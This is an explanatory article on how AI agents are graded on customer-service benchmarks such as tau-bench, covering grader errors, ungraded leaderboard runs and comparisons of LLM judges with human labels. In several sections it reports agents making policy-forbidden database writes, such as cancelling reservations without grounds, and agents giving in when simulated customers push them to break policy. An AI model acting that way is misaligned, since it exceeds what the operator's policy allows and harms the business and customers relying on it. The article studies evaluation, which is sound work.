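# Human audits and automatic labels in the evaluation of AI agents: when the grader makes the mistake

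## How an agent's run gets its grade, and how the grade can be wrong

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it look up information and change things such as a booking, a file or a web form over many steps. Developers and researchers measure agents on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks, each with a rule for deciding whether an attempt succeeded. A run is one attempt at one task, from the first message to the end, and its transcript is the record of its messages, tool calls and tool results. A leaderboard can be based on thousands of runs, more than people are willing to read, so software does nearly all of the grading. The grader is the script, test suite, language model or other software that assigns the verdict, and that verdict is called an automatic label.

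When a grader makes a mistake, it usually appears in the results as a failure or success of the agent, because the score doesn't show where the error came from. The main way to find such mistakes is a human audit, in which people read some of the transcripts, reach their own verdicts (the human labels) and compare them with the automatic ones.

### One cancellation request

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), now a common test for agents, simulates a customer-service desk. Its airline half has 50 tasks and a database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. A second language model plays the customer, following an instruction that the agent never sees. The agent gets a policy document and a set of tools, six of which write to the database. Each task also has a hidden reference answer, which consists of the database writes that the benchmark's creators recorded as correct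 and any facts that the agent must tell the customer. A successor, *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), keeps the airline and retail desks and adds a telecom desk, where the simulated customer also has tools and can, for example, switch off airplane mode on a simulated phone.

Suppose the customer asks to cancel a reservation. The airline policy allows this within 24 hours of booking, or if the airline itself cancelled the flight. Otherwise, business passengers can still cancel, but economy passengers need insurance and a reason it covers, such as illness or bad weather. The cancellation tool enforces none of these rules, as the policy warns the agent. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) traces, step by step, a run in which the conversation never established any ground for cancelling, so the agent should have refused. It called the tool anyway, the database recorded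 the cancellation, and the conversation ended politely.

The grading software then checks whether to grade the run at all. In tau-bench, it calculates the reward only when the run formally ends, which happens when the simulated customer emits a stop marker or the agent calls a terminating tool, such as a transfer to a human. Liu (2026) points out in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* that an agent that closes conversations differently may never trigger the calculation. The missing grade is then usually stored as a zero, which looks exactly like a failure.

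If the grader does run, it resets the database, replays the reference actions on the clean copy and compares the result with the database that the agent left behind. The two must be identical. For the forbidden cancellation the reference answer contains no write, so the cancelled reservation produces a mismatch. A further check searches the agent's messages for the required facts as literal strings of characters. In a retail example from Yao and colleagues, the messages must contain "54.04" and "41.64". An agent that rounded the first amount to 54 dollars would fail this check, and an agent that gave both figures but swapped their meanings would pass it. The stored score is the product

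r = r_action × r_output,

where each factor is 0 or 1, so one miss on either side makes the whole run a failure.

The replay can use the same environment object that the agent used. Anything that object logs during the replay goes into the same list as the agent's own actions, so the stored record may mix the two.

Many teams have no reference answer and use an LLM judge, a language model prompted to read a transcript and return a verdict. Im's software kept the first 600 characters of each tool result and dropped the middle of any transcript longer than 12,000 characters. The basic judge received neither the policy nor the reference answer. The software counted an unreadable reply as a fail, and it called the judge twice and counted a split vote as a pass. These choices are reasonable enough, but each can change a grade even when the agent did the same thing. The database comparison failed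 the forbidden cancellation, but the judge passed it.

A pass can mean different things on different tasks in the same benchmark. Barres and colleagues allow five kinds of check: the database comparison, assertions about the final state, assertions in ordinary language about the conversation, the required facts, and a search for the expected actions. Each task uses some subset of these, and the telecom tasks use only the assertions about the final state.

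### What each grader has to go on

The database comparison is a state check, a grader that compares a system's final state with a reference. State checks are fast, inexpensive and repeatable, and an agent can't pass one just by claiming success. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a booking agent announces a successful booking, but its grade depends on whether the reservation exists in the database. *Counsel* (2026), a dataset for testing judges, describes tau-bench's method as an objective measurement of whether the agent fulfilled the request.

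A state check doesn't examine how an agent reached the final state. Yao and colleagues warn that a full score may therefore be necessary but not sufficient for success. An agent could violate the policy by processing a return without asking the customer to confirm it, and still leave the same database as an agent that asked. A full score is necessary only if the reference answer is the only correct outcome. To try to ensure this, Yao and colleagues ran each retail task more than 40 times and inspected those with little or no success. Yet Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a tau2-bench flight-booking task after finding a loophole in the policy and getting the customer a better result than the reference answer.

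The usual grader for coding agents is a set of unit tests, small programs that run the agent's code and check what it does. SWE-bench Verified gives the agent a reported bug from a public Python project, and the agent's change passes if the tests that used to fail now succeed and no other test breaks. Unit tests check only the behavior their writers thought to test, and they don't measure whether the code is readable or fits the project. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which project maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed. Tests can also be too narrow and reject a correct solution that their writers did not foresee.

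An LLM judge can assess things that the other graders cannot, such as whether the agent asked for confirmation or explained a refusal clearly. Its limits follow from its definition. You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, write the ordinary kind of judge as a function

ŷ = J(x, C),

where x is the item under evaluation (here the transcript), C is whatever else the prompt supplies (a rubric, a policy, a reference answer) and ŷ is the verdict. The judge has no evidence outside x and C. If the true state of the database, a file or a web page is not in the supplied text, the judge must guess it, or take the agent's word for it. You and colleagues survey a newer kind of judge that can query the environment before deciding. This removes the limit in principle, provided that the judge looks in the right place.

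### The grader's context error

A grader's context error is a wrong label caused by what the grader received, lacked or misread, or by the question it had to answer, rather than by what the agent did. "Context" here means everything the grader works from: the transcript as the software trimmed it, the reference answer, the rubric and the wording of the question. The definition is hard to apply because a stored verdict looks the same whatever caused it.

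In an invented variant of the cancellation run, the customer has an economy ticket, booked a week ago, and says she is ill. The agent looks up the reservation early on and cancels it about forty messages later. An LLM judge marks the run as a fail on the grounds that nothing shows insurance covered the cancellation.

Perhaps her insurance purchase appears at character 900 of the reservation record, but the judge's copy stopped at character 600. In that case, the agent was right and the label is a grader's context error. Restoring the missing text should change the verdict.

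Or the record says that she had no insurance. The agent read this and, forty messages later, acted as if it had read the opposite. This is the agent's own loss of context, a real failure, and the label is correct. (With a trimmed transcript the judge would have been right by luck, which is worth knowing before trusting it on the next run.)

The judge might instead see the complete record, including the insurance, and fail the run once but pass it on nine further calls. That error is random noise, and a majority vote over several calls removes most of it. With the trimmed record, the judge would probably make the same mistake on all ten calls.

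Finally, the record may show that the customer has insurance, but she said only that she "didn't feel up to the trip". The policy does not make clear whether that counts as illness, and two careful people with all the evidence could disagree. The task is ambiguous, so giving the grader better input will not produce a correct label, because the task does not determine one. Anthropic's test for a good task is that two experts would independently reach the same verdict.

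The simulated customer can also spoil a run. Barres and colleagues found that it made errors in 40% of the retail conversations they examined and 16% of the telecom ones. The errors were critical in 12% of retail conversations and 6% of telecom conversations, if those figures are read as shares of all conversations examined. An auditor who finds that the customer did not follow its script should blame neither the agent nor the grader.

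Kirgis and colleagues reviewed the 50 airline tasks of tau-bench and judged 25 faulty. In nine, the reference answer conflicted with the policy, in several cases by requiring a cancellation that the policy forbids. An agent that obeys the policy on these tasks fails because the reference answer is bad, which is a grader's context error. Eight tasks had ambiguous instructions. The other eight had database or grading errors, which need to be sorted one by one. A type error that marked correct actions as wrong is the grader's error, while a flight date that differs between two records misleads the agent before grading starts. Reviewers can also disagree about which tasks are faulty. A team at Amazon had separately flagged 24 tasks, and the two reviews agreed on 41 of the 50.

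### Forms the error takes

The documented cases differ mainly in where the grader's context went wrong.

- The grader never ran. The pipeline stored a default zero and the leaderboard counted it as a failure.
- The record holds entries that the agent did not make. Liu found reference actions, replayed by the grader, in the archived lists of what agents had done.
- The software cut the evidence. The agent acted on a fact that the trimming rule removed from the grader's copy.
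- The rubric had no place for the fault. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a food-ordering agent whose judge scored intent, brand voice and personalization. A suspected bug could go only into an optional free-text note, and a separate pass/fail verdict, with no connection to those scores, decided what shipped.
- The question asked was not the one meant. In the experiment behind *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026), several agents worked together, and the judge's test for a hallucination was contradiction. An agent that reported a teammate's wrong value, and attributed it to the teammate, counted as hallucinating.
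- The grader required something that the agent had no way to know. Anthropic mentions tests in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, that expected a script at a file path missing from the task description. The evaluation organization METR found tasks of its own that told agents to reach a certain score while the grading demanded that they exceed it, so agents that followed the instruction lost to agents that ignored it.

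A stronger judge model would not fix most of these errors, because it still could not read text that the software removed or run if nothing called it. Kirgis and colleagues recommend logging the grader's input, rubric and decision next to the agent's submission. Without that log, an auditor can see that a label is wrong but often cannot tell why.

### Counting the mistakes

To measure a grader, auditors need a human reference. Typically two people label the same runs independently, then settle their disagreements on the evidence. The result is the adjudicated label. Setting these labels against the automatic ones gives a two-by-two table, here with invented numbers for 100 runs:

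| | People: pass | People: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader: pass | 54 | 16 | 70 |
| Grader: fail | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The grader passed 16 runs that the people failed (false passes) and failed 6 that the people passed (false fails). The success rate is 70% by the grader's labels and 60% by the people's. The rates differ by only ten percentage points, even though 22 labels are wrong, because the false fails offset some of the false passes.

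Sensitivity is the share of truly successful runs that the grader passes, 54/60 or 0.90. Specificity is the share of truly failed runs that it fails, 24/40 or 0.60. This grader recognizes success well but is poor at catching failure. Some papers treat "fail" as the thing to detect, which swaps the two numbers. Papers also differ on whether the false-pass rate is 16 out of the 40 failed runs or 16 out of all 100 runs. Im's figures are shares of all runs, since the false passes, false fails and agreement add up to one for each grader.

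Raw agreement is the share of runs on which grader and people gave the same verdict, (54 + 24)/100 = 0.78. This sounds decent until one notices that a grader which passed everything, without reading a word, would score 0.60. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement of this sort:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the raw agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance if each side kept its overall pass rate but assigned labels at random. In the table p_e = 0.70 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.54, so κ = 0.24/0.46, or about 0.52. The grader that passes everything has a kappa of zero. Kappa can also be misleading when nearly all runs have the same label, so it should accompany the table, not replace it.

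None of these numbers can come from the grader alone. Having a judge grade the same runs twice measures its reliability, which is how well it agrees with itself under the same conditions. An unreliable judge is no use, but a reliable one can still lack validity, which is whether its verdicts track what they are supposed to measure. Context errors tend to repeat exactly, because a trimming rule removes the same characters on every call and a rubric with a gap has the same gap each time. A state check with a wrong reference answer always returns the same wrong label. Im's judge repeated its own verdict on 98.2% of runs and matched the benchmark's scoring on 56.2%. The benchmark's reference answers can also be wrong, so that gap doesn't show which of the two graders made the mistake. Im therefore had two people label 120 of the runs without access to any grader's verdict.

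## Runs that a public leaderboard stored as failures without grading them

Although human auditors take for granted that the grader reached a verdict, it did so on only about half the runs of one agent on a well-known public leaderboard.

The leaderboard is the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), run by a team at Princeton University. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) report 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000 in total. They knew that agent software can fail silently and make a model look worse than it is, so they modified the software to prevent this, and they published all the logs. In 2026 Liu used those logs to check the published scores, and did the same for tau2-bench's own leaderboard. The size of the errors Liu found is a little alarming, given that the audit took only a few days and needed no new agent runs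 or model calls.

### Two scaffolds at the airline desk

A scaffold is the set of prompts, tools and control logic that turns a language model into an agent. On tau-bench's airline tasks, HAL compares models under two scaffolds. Tool-Calling is a simple one that the benchmark's developers supply. The Generalist is HAL's own, and it uses the same general-purpose setup on every benchmark where HAL tried it. (HAL removed a third scaffold, Few-Shot, in December 2025, because its demonstration file contained tasks from the test.)

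The Generalist did badly compared with Tool-Calling. HAL's results page, *TAU-bench Airline*, lists OpenAI's o4-mini at its high reasoning setting with 56% using Tool-Calling and 18% using the Generalist. Liu pooled all the models and found the Generalist 13 points behind on tasks whose reference answer includes an action other than ending the conversation.

Kapoor and colleagues conclude that being general makes an agent perform worse, but the comparisons they report come from benchmarks other than the airline one. A specialized scaffold beat the Generalist in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce published research, and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. Liu's audit doesn't affect those results, but it does mean that the airline scores, as published, can't be added to the evidence.

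### Why nothing called the grader

An airline run contains two loops. In one, the model talks with the simulated customer, and the grader runs only when that loop formally ends. In the other, which the scaffold runs, the model writes something, a tool runs and the result goes back to the model.

Tool-Calling keeps its loop going until the environment marks the conversation as over, so it rarely stops before grading. The Generalist can decide for itself that it has finished. Suppose it has just changed a customer's flight:

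1. The database records the change.
2. The agent writes a closing message saying that the flight is changed, and treats this as its final answer.
3. The scaffold's loop ends. The customer has not emitted the stop marker, and the agent has not called a terminating tool.
4. Nothing calls the reward function, so the reward stays at its default of zero.
5. HAL saves the zero, and the leaderboard averages it with the real failures.

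Liu found that the grader had run on 51% of the Generalist's runs and 98% of Tool-Calling's, so nearly all of the score lost to missing grades was the Generalist's. If the fractions had been similar, both scores would have dropped and the comparison might have stayed roughly fair.

To distinguish graded failures from ungraded runs, Liu checked each run's list of actions, where the grader leaves a copy of the reference actions when it replays them. Liu counted a run as graded if its list contained this copy or if its stored reward was positive. This method works only for tasks that have reference actions to replay. The number of records per run of the benchmark suggests that 41 of the 50 tasks do, and Liu's accuracy figures cover only those. On the other nine, a graded failure and an ungraded run leave the same record.

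Liu's first version of the rule required the copied actions to come at the end of the list, so it missed 73 Generalist runs in which other entries followed them. Liu posted a correction in early November, and the figures here are the corrected ones. Re-running the grader at each recorded ending reproduced the stored reward in all 1,951 graded records, which is a strong check on the new classification.

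### Grading the other half

Liu graded the remaining runs by installing the version of tau-bench that HAL's setup specifies, replaying each agent's recorded actions with the simulated customer switched off, and applying the benchmark's usual checks. HAL had used slightly different reference answers on three of the 50 tasks, so Liu repeated the grading with those answers, and the pooled figures did not change.

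The Generalist's accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.43, which closed the 13-point gap. The rise varied a lot by model:

| Model | Generalist, published | Generalist, all runs graded | Tool-Calling, re-graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.41 | 0.50 | no run |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
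| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| o3 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| o4-mini | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.41 |

The Generalist still scores lower for seven of the nine models that ran with both scaffolds. For five of those seven, the difference is three points or less, and one task out of 41 changes the score by 2.4 points. The pooled gap closes partly because Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash score about ten points higher with the Generalist. With one or two passes through 41 tasks per model, even ten-point differences could be luck (a single pass with a score near 0.4 has a standard error of about eight points), so the table doesn't show which scaffold suits which model. The rise from 0.30 to 0.43 is more reliable because it compares two gradings of the same runs.

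Liu tested the replay on runs that already had a grade, and it reproduced the stored verdict for 97% of Tool-Calling runs but only 84% of Generalist runs. In nearly all of the Generalist disagreements, the original grader had passed the run and the replay failed it. If the replay errs in the same direction on the ungraded runs, the Generalist's true score under the benchmark's rule is somewhat higher than 0.43. That is a reasonable guess, but nobody can check it directly because those runs have no original grade.

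### Tasks that an agent can pass by changing nothing

A more serious doubt is whether the new passes show that the agent handled the task correctly. In some airline tasks, such as the one with the forbidden cancellation, the reference answer may look up a reservation but leaves the database unchanged. An agent therefore passes the database comparison if it makes no changes, for whatever reason. Liu cites earlier work by Zhu and colleagues, who found that tau-bench counts even empty responses as successes.

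Grading an unfinished conversation is generous to the agent on these tasks. Kirgis and colleagues found that in 13 of the 25 airline tasks they had judged sound, the simulated customer is told to push the agent to break the policy. GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the two looked about equally reliable by the benchmark's own measure. An agent that refuses once and then ends its own loop never receives the second or third request. The database is unchanged, so the run passes the replay check, but the agent might have given way if the conversation had gone on.

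Tasks that require a write to the database are better evidence, because the agent must have made the right change before it stopped. The Generalist's score on these tasks rose from 0.28 to 0.33, and Liu counts 23 solved tasks that the leaderboard had stored as failures.

The pooled score is a weighted average, so even if almost every task had needed a write, those tasks could explain only about five points of the 13-point rise. The rest, at least eight points, comes from tasks on which an unchanged database was correct. HAL's missing grades hid some real successes. How many more they hid depends on what the agents would have done with a few more turns, which replaying the saved actions can't show.

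Liu also took the benchmark's rule as given, including its bad reference answers. In HAL's reliability section, the page *τ-bench (airline, original)* warns about the faulty tasks and links to a cleaner set of 26. Kirgis and colleagues calculated the share of tasks that an agent solves five times out of five, and the average across 13 agents rose from 20.8% to 40.0% when they dropped the 25 tasks they considered faulty. These figures imply an average of under 2% on the dropped tasks, so no agent could reliably pass them, and an ungraded run on one of them would probably have failed anyway. The 0.43 is therefore closer to the score HAL should have published under tau-bench's rule than to the share of customers the agent served correctly.

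### The grader's actions in the agent's record

When the grader did run, its replay added actions to the environment's list, and HAL archived the whole list as the record of what the agent had done. Liu found actions written by the grader in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 records the agent had made no tool calls, so every action attributed to it came from the grader.

This can mislead anyone who audits the records by hand. If an agent wrongly refuses to cancel a reservation for a customer who is entitled to cancel, the grader replays the reference answer, finds that the databases differ and correctly fails the run. But the archived list now ends with a cancellation of that reservation. An auditor who works from the list would think that the agent had cancelled it, overrule the grader and wrongly report a false fail.

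The list can also make a good run look bad. If the agent did cancel the reservation, the cancellation appears twice, once from the agent and once from the grader. A new booking would appear twice too, which could look as if the agent had charged the customer for two tickets.

A second auditor doesn't help much here, because two people who read the same list independently will tend to make the same mistake, and their high agreement will then look like evidence that the labels are good. An LLM judge that receives the list has the same problem. Sections of a record that look like the agent's work but came from the grader can mislead any reader, human or software.

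Auditors can avoid the problem by reading the model's outputs, which the archives store separately. Liu extracted the tool calls from these outputs and matched them, in order, with the recorded actions by tool name and arguments. Any unmatched action was the grader's. The 73 runs that Liu first misclassified show that cutting off the end of the list would not have worked.

Kirgis and colleagues ran their own airline study through HAL's software and gave their LLM judges the agents' logs. The grader's actions may have affected some of their labels, depending on which parts of the logs the judges and the human checkers used. Their recommendation that evaluators read logs is still good, but as Liu points out, it relies on logs that show who wrote each entry.

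### The same saved runs under a newer grader

Benchmark developers sometimes fix a grader and apply the new version to old runs, which costs far less than running the agents again. Liu treats this regrading as a new measurement that can introduce its own errors, not as mere bookkeeping. To test this on tau2-bench, Liu installed four versions of the software side by side, then varied the grading code and the task data separately to see which changed the scores.

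The most reassuring case is the banking desk, which tau2-bench added after its original three. The maintainers corrected the grading there, announced the correction and published the scores before and after. The fix, which Liu considers correct, changed the order of the models on the leaderboard, so anyone who had cited the earlier ranking had relied on faulty grading. Liu's own setup doesn't seem to cause such differences, since it exactly reproduced Claude Opus 4.5's official banking score of 24.74%.

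New criteria for tau2-bench's airline tasks changed the verdicts on 77 of 800 saved runs, although the agents' actions were the same. The criteria changed in a March 2026 release that, according to Barres, one of the benchmark's developers, included fixes to tasks from the community. If a paper compares a model graded in February with one graded in April, part of the difference may come from the criteria, and readers can't tell how much from the scores alone.

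The telecom case was a bug in the re-grading software. tau2-bench has a solo mode, in which there is no simulated customer and the agent operates the customer's phone itself. Re-grading a saved run means rebuilding its environment and repeating the agent's actions there, so the software has to use the same mode as the original run. It failed to recognize one variant of solo mode and built the wrong environment for four files of saved runs. Tool calls then returned different results from those recorded, and the final state no longer met the requirements.

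The software warned about each mismatched call but kept running and reported a score as usual. Scores for the four files fell by 59 to 82 points, with one file dropping from 0.72 to 0.10 and another from 0.99 to 0.17. Most people would be suspicious of a drop from 0.99 to 0.17 if they saw both scores, but someone who saw only the 0.17 could easily conclude that the agent was weak. A similar bug that changed scores by, say, four points would probably go unnoticed even in a side-by-side comparison.

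### What the maintainers changed, and what stayed the same

Liu reported three problems to HAL on September 3, 2026: the ungraded runs, the grader's actions in the records, and a cost column that counted nested model calls twice in some rows but not others. The double counting raised the reported total cost by 36.5% across the 133 runs with usable data. The maintainers replied on October 7 that they had reproduced all three problems on their own archive, and they added disclosures to the leaderboard. Liu credits them without reservation, and five weeks is fast for a project that had stopped adding new models.

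In mid-November, after the disclosures, the home page of Princeton University's *HAL* still showed the old airline results and costs, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet under the Generalist agent and o4-mini under the Tool-Calling agent tied at 56%. For the top CORE-Bench Hard result, the same page lists both the automatic score of 77.8% and the 95.5% that the team reached by scoring the runs manually, but it lists no manual score for the airline results.

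The archived logs can't easily change either, since other people have already downloaded them. Someone who got the airline records before October, or who copies a score from an older paper, won't see the disclosure. Liu suggests adding a list of known errors to the archive.

For tau2-bench, an outside contributor proposed one fix for the solo-mode bug and another that makes the re-grading command report how many tool results failed to match. The second was still waiting for approval when Liu's paper appeared in early November. Version 2.0 of the benchmark partly solves the comparison problem by keeping older results on a separate leaderboard tab, with a warning that they are not comparable with the newer ones.

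Liu examined two leaderboards, which are too few to show how common such errors are. Liu expects to find more cases elsewhere because many projects combine agents, graders and logging software that different people wrote at different times. Liu also cites an audit of 50 popular training and evaluation repositories, none of which reported the number of failed or skipped runs alongside the main score. This suggests that readers would have trouble noticing ungraded runs in most projects, but it doesn't show how many projects have them.

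The errors matter for finer comparisons, such as which scaffold to use or whether a more expensive model is worth its price. HAL breaks down its results by scaffold and cost so that people can make these comparisons. The errors probably don't matter to someone who only wants to know whether this year's models beat last year's, because Liu found no case in which they changed the order of model generations.

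## Four automatic graders and two people score the same conversations

Graders can reach opposite verdicts even when each one runs on a complete conversation. Im measured how often this happens by scoring 2,160 tau2-bench runs with four automatic graders and comparing the results with human labels for 120 of them.

The runs cover all 50 airline tasks and 40 retail tasks. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, attempted each task three times in each of four setups. One setup was plain, and the other three had safeguards that checked database changes before the agent made them. The model calls cost roughly $100, so most teams could afford to repeat the experiment. Because each task appears 24 times, the 2,160 runs are far from independent. Im's confidence intervals allow for this by resampling whole tasks.

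### What each grader had to work with

The state check is tau2-bench's own scoring and uses the full reference answer. The judge is GPT-4.1-mini, which saw only the shortened transcript and the simulated customer's instructions. The policy judge is the same model with the same prompt plus the complete policy document, so comparing the two judges isolates the effect of the document.

The fourth grader, which Im calls the boundary evaluator, needs no model. It combines two facts about a run: whether the task expects a write to the database, and whether a write happened. A task expects a write if its reference answer includes at least one. A write happened if the tool log shows a call to a writing tool that returned anything other than an error. That gives four possible outcomes:

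| | The agent wrote to the database | The agent wrote nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The task expects a write | Correct action (pass) | Missed action (fail) |
| The task expects no write | Premature commitment (fail) | Correct refusal (pass) |

This boundary check ignores what the agent wrote. If a customer is entitled to cancel one reservation and the agent cancels a different one, the check still labels the outcome "correct action". Im offers the check as a minimum standard for other methods.

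The two people saw the policy, the full transcript and the results of every write, but no reference answer. They answered three yes-or-no questions about each run. The task question was whether the agent handled a legitimate request correctly or properly turned down an illegitimate one. The policy question was whether the agent complied with the policy, judged on how things stood at the end. The commitment question was whether the agent was right to write or to hold back. The answers can differ within a run. In an example from Im's labeling guide, the agent confirms a request correctly but applies it to the wrong item, which counts as a yes on policy and a no on task and commitment.

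### The forbidden cancellation, graded again

The state check failed the airline run with the forbidden cancellation, but the judge passed it, presumably because the transcript shows a polite conversation in which the customer got what they asked for. The boundary check also failed it, with the label "premature commitment", which helps a developer see what kind of mistake to look for.

Im doesn't report the policy judge's verdict on this run, but that judge passed every forbidden write in the labeled sample. A person following the labeling guide would answer no to all three questions.

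In 60 of the 540 runs without safeguards, the agent made a write that the task did not allow. Of those 60 runs, 58 were at the airline desk.

### A judge that passes almost everything

The judge agreed with itself on 98.2% of runs but with the state check on only 56.2%. Im takes the 98.2% as evidence that the gap between the two graders is stable rather than random.

That is right, but the 98.2% is less impressive than it looks because the judge passed 95.6% of all runs. A grader that passed runs at random at that rate would agree with itself about 92% of the time. The judge passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that the state check failed, and failed only 17 of the 1,153 runs that the state check passed.

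A grader that passed every run would have matched the state check on 53.4% of runs, and the judge's 56.2% is only 2.8 points higher. Cohen's kappa is about 0.07. Among the runs the judge passed, 55% also passed the state check, compared with 53% of all runs. The judge's fails were rare but more informative, since the state check also failed 78 of those 95 runs.

Of the 929 runs that the judge passed and the state check failed, slightly under half also failed the boundary check, which means the agent either made a forbidden write or left out a required one. In the rest, the agent wrote or refrained from writing as expected but still failed the state check, for example by changing the wrong item.

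### What the human labels add

When two graders disagree, the human labels help show which one made the mistake. Im chose the 120 runs to include many disagreements, then weighted each run by the number it represented, so the percentages below are estimates for all 2,160 runs. The last row shows a rule that always answers yes.

| Grader | Agrees on task | Agrees on policy | Agrees on commitment | False passes (task) | False fails (task) |
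|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State check | 81.8% | 65.3% | 75.8% | 7.0% | 11.2% |
| Judge | 58.4% | 67.2% | 57.5% | 39.9% | 1.8% |
| Policy judge | 62.2% | 67.1% | 60.0% | 37.8% | 0.0% |
| Boundary check | 76.6% | 59.5% | 70.8% | 21.6% | 1.9% |
| Always yes | 56.8% | 68.8% | 55.6% | 43.2% | 0.0% |

The false-pass and false-fail rates are shares of all runs. People failed 43.2% of runs on the task question, and the judge's false-pass rate was 39.9%, so the judge passed about 92% of the runs that people failed. The boundary check passed half of those runs, and the state check passed about 16%.

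The state check has the best overall record, but it still makes mistakes. It failed 9 of the 55 runs that people considered correct on all three questions. These false fails make up 11.2% of all runs, while the runs that the judge passed and the state check failed make up 43%. False fails can therefore explain at most about a quarter of those disagreements.

### Eleven forbidden writes

In 11 of the sampled runs, people confirmed that the agent made a forbidden write. The judge and the policy judge passed all 11 runs, and the state check and the boundary check failed all 11. When Im gave the two judges the full transcripts, the judge still passed 10 and the policy judge still passed all 11, so shortened evidence doesn't explain their result.

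The other two graders' perfect scores deserve less credit because of how Im chose the 11 runs. Im counted a run if people rejected the decision to write and the task expected no write. An unexpected write fails the boundary check by definition and nearly always fails the state check, because it changes the database. The human labels do confirm that the benchmark was right to expect no write in these 11 cases.

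A fairer test uses all 53 runs in which people thought the agent had made the wrong decision about writing. The state check failed 40 of these, the boundary check 24 and the judge 8. Most of the boundary check's misses were writes that the task expected but that had the wrong content or came at the wrong time. The boundary check also failed 6 of the 67 runs in which people thought the decision was right.

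A bigger problem with comparing the boundary check to a judge is that the check starts with the answer to the hardest question in the task, which is whether the simulated customer was entitled to a cancellation. That is the only reference information the check uses, but the judge had to work it out from the conversation.

Im suggests that a company without reference answers could specify in advance, for each type of request, whether a write should follow. That would work for a request such as "what time is my flight?", which never needs a write, but not for "cancel my reservation", which the agent should sometimes carry out and sometimes refuse. To handle cancellations, the company would have to program the policy's conditions, which would make the check much more complicated but perhaps useful.

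The boundary check also inherits mistakes in the reference answers. Kirgis and colleagues found that the reference answers for some original airline tasks required cancellations that the policy forbids. An agent that broke the policy by making such a cancellation would pass the boundary check and probably the state check, so agreement between these two graders is not independent confirmation.

### A stronger judge, with and without the policy

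GPT-4.1-mini is a small model, so Im graded the 120 labeled runs again with two stronger OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and the newer reasoning model GPT-5.6 Sol. All three models received full transcripts this time.

| Judge | Forbidden writes passed (of 11) | Fully correct runs failed (of 55) | Agrees on task | False passes (task) | False fails (task) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | 1 | 60.4% | 38.5% | 1.1% |
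| GPT-4.1-mini with policy | 11 | 0 | 61.5% | 38.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 | 61.7% | 33.1% | 5.3% |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 10 | 3 | 61.5% | 34.0% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 | 73.7% | 13.1% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 40 | 58.0% | 0.0% | 42.0% |

Moving from GPT-4.1-mini to GPT-4.1 made little difference. GPT-5.6 Sol was clearly better without the policy, and its false passes and false fails were about equal, but it still passed more than half of the forbidden writes. Its agreement with people on the task was 2.9 points below the boundary check's, but the confidence interval runs from 14 points below to 8 above, so this is little evidence of which is better. Its agreement was also below the state check's, by a margin that was only just significant under Im's test.

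The policy document had almost no effect on the two older models but a large effect on GPT-5.6 Sol. With the document, GPT-5.6 Sol caught all 11 forbidden writes but also failed 40 of the 55 fully correct runs. By the weighted figures, it failed about 85% of all runs. A grader that failed 85% of runs at random would catch about nine of the 11 on average, so catching all of them is weak evidence that the model had learned to recognize a forbidden write.

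This strict judge might still be useful for screening, because people agreed with its task verdict on every run it passed. A team could accept those runs and send the rest to human reviewers, who would still have to read about 85% of the transcripts.

Im doesn't sort the 40 wrong rejections by cause. The judge may have enforced procedural rules, such as asking for confirmation before a write, while the people judged compliance by the final state and forgave missteps that the agent had corrected. Li (2026) found something similar in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, which gave the policy to four judges from three companies and had them grade older tau-bench runs by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The benchmark's reward put the two agents nine points apart, but one judge reversed their order because it penalized a procedural habit that the reward ignores. If the habit does break the written policy,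 that judge may have applied the policy correctly but measured something different from the benchmark.

### Why "always compliant" was hard to beat

No grader in the main comparison scored higher on policy than the rule that labels every run compliant. That rule detects no violations and scores 68.8% only because people judged about that share of runs to be compliant.

The judge and the policy judge scored 67.2% and 67.1%, almost the same as the rule, because they also passed nearly everything. The state check and the boundary check scored lower because they fail runs for reasons unrelated to policy. An agent that changes the wrong item or gives up on a permitted request may not have violated the policy. GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy scored lowest, at 46.0%, because it failed so many compliant runs.

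These results leave open whether a judge can assess policy compliance, because Im's judges gave one overall verdict per run, which Im compared with each of the three human labels. A judge asked specifically about policy, with the same instruction to consider only the final state, might do better. The human labels are also least certain for policy, where the two annotators agreed least. Im therefore declines to rank the graders on policy compliance, which seems right.

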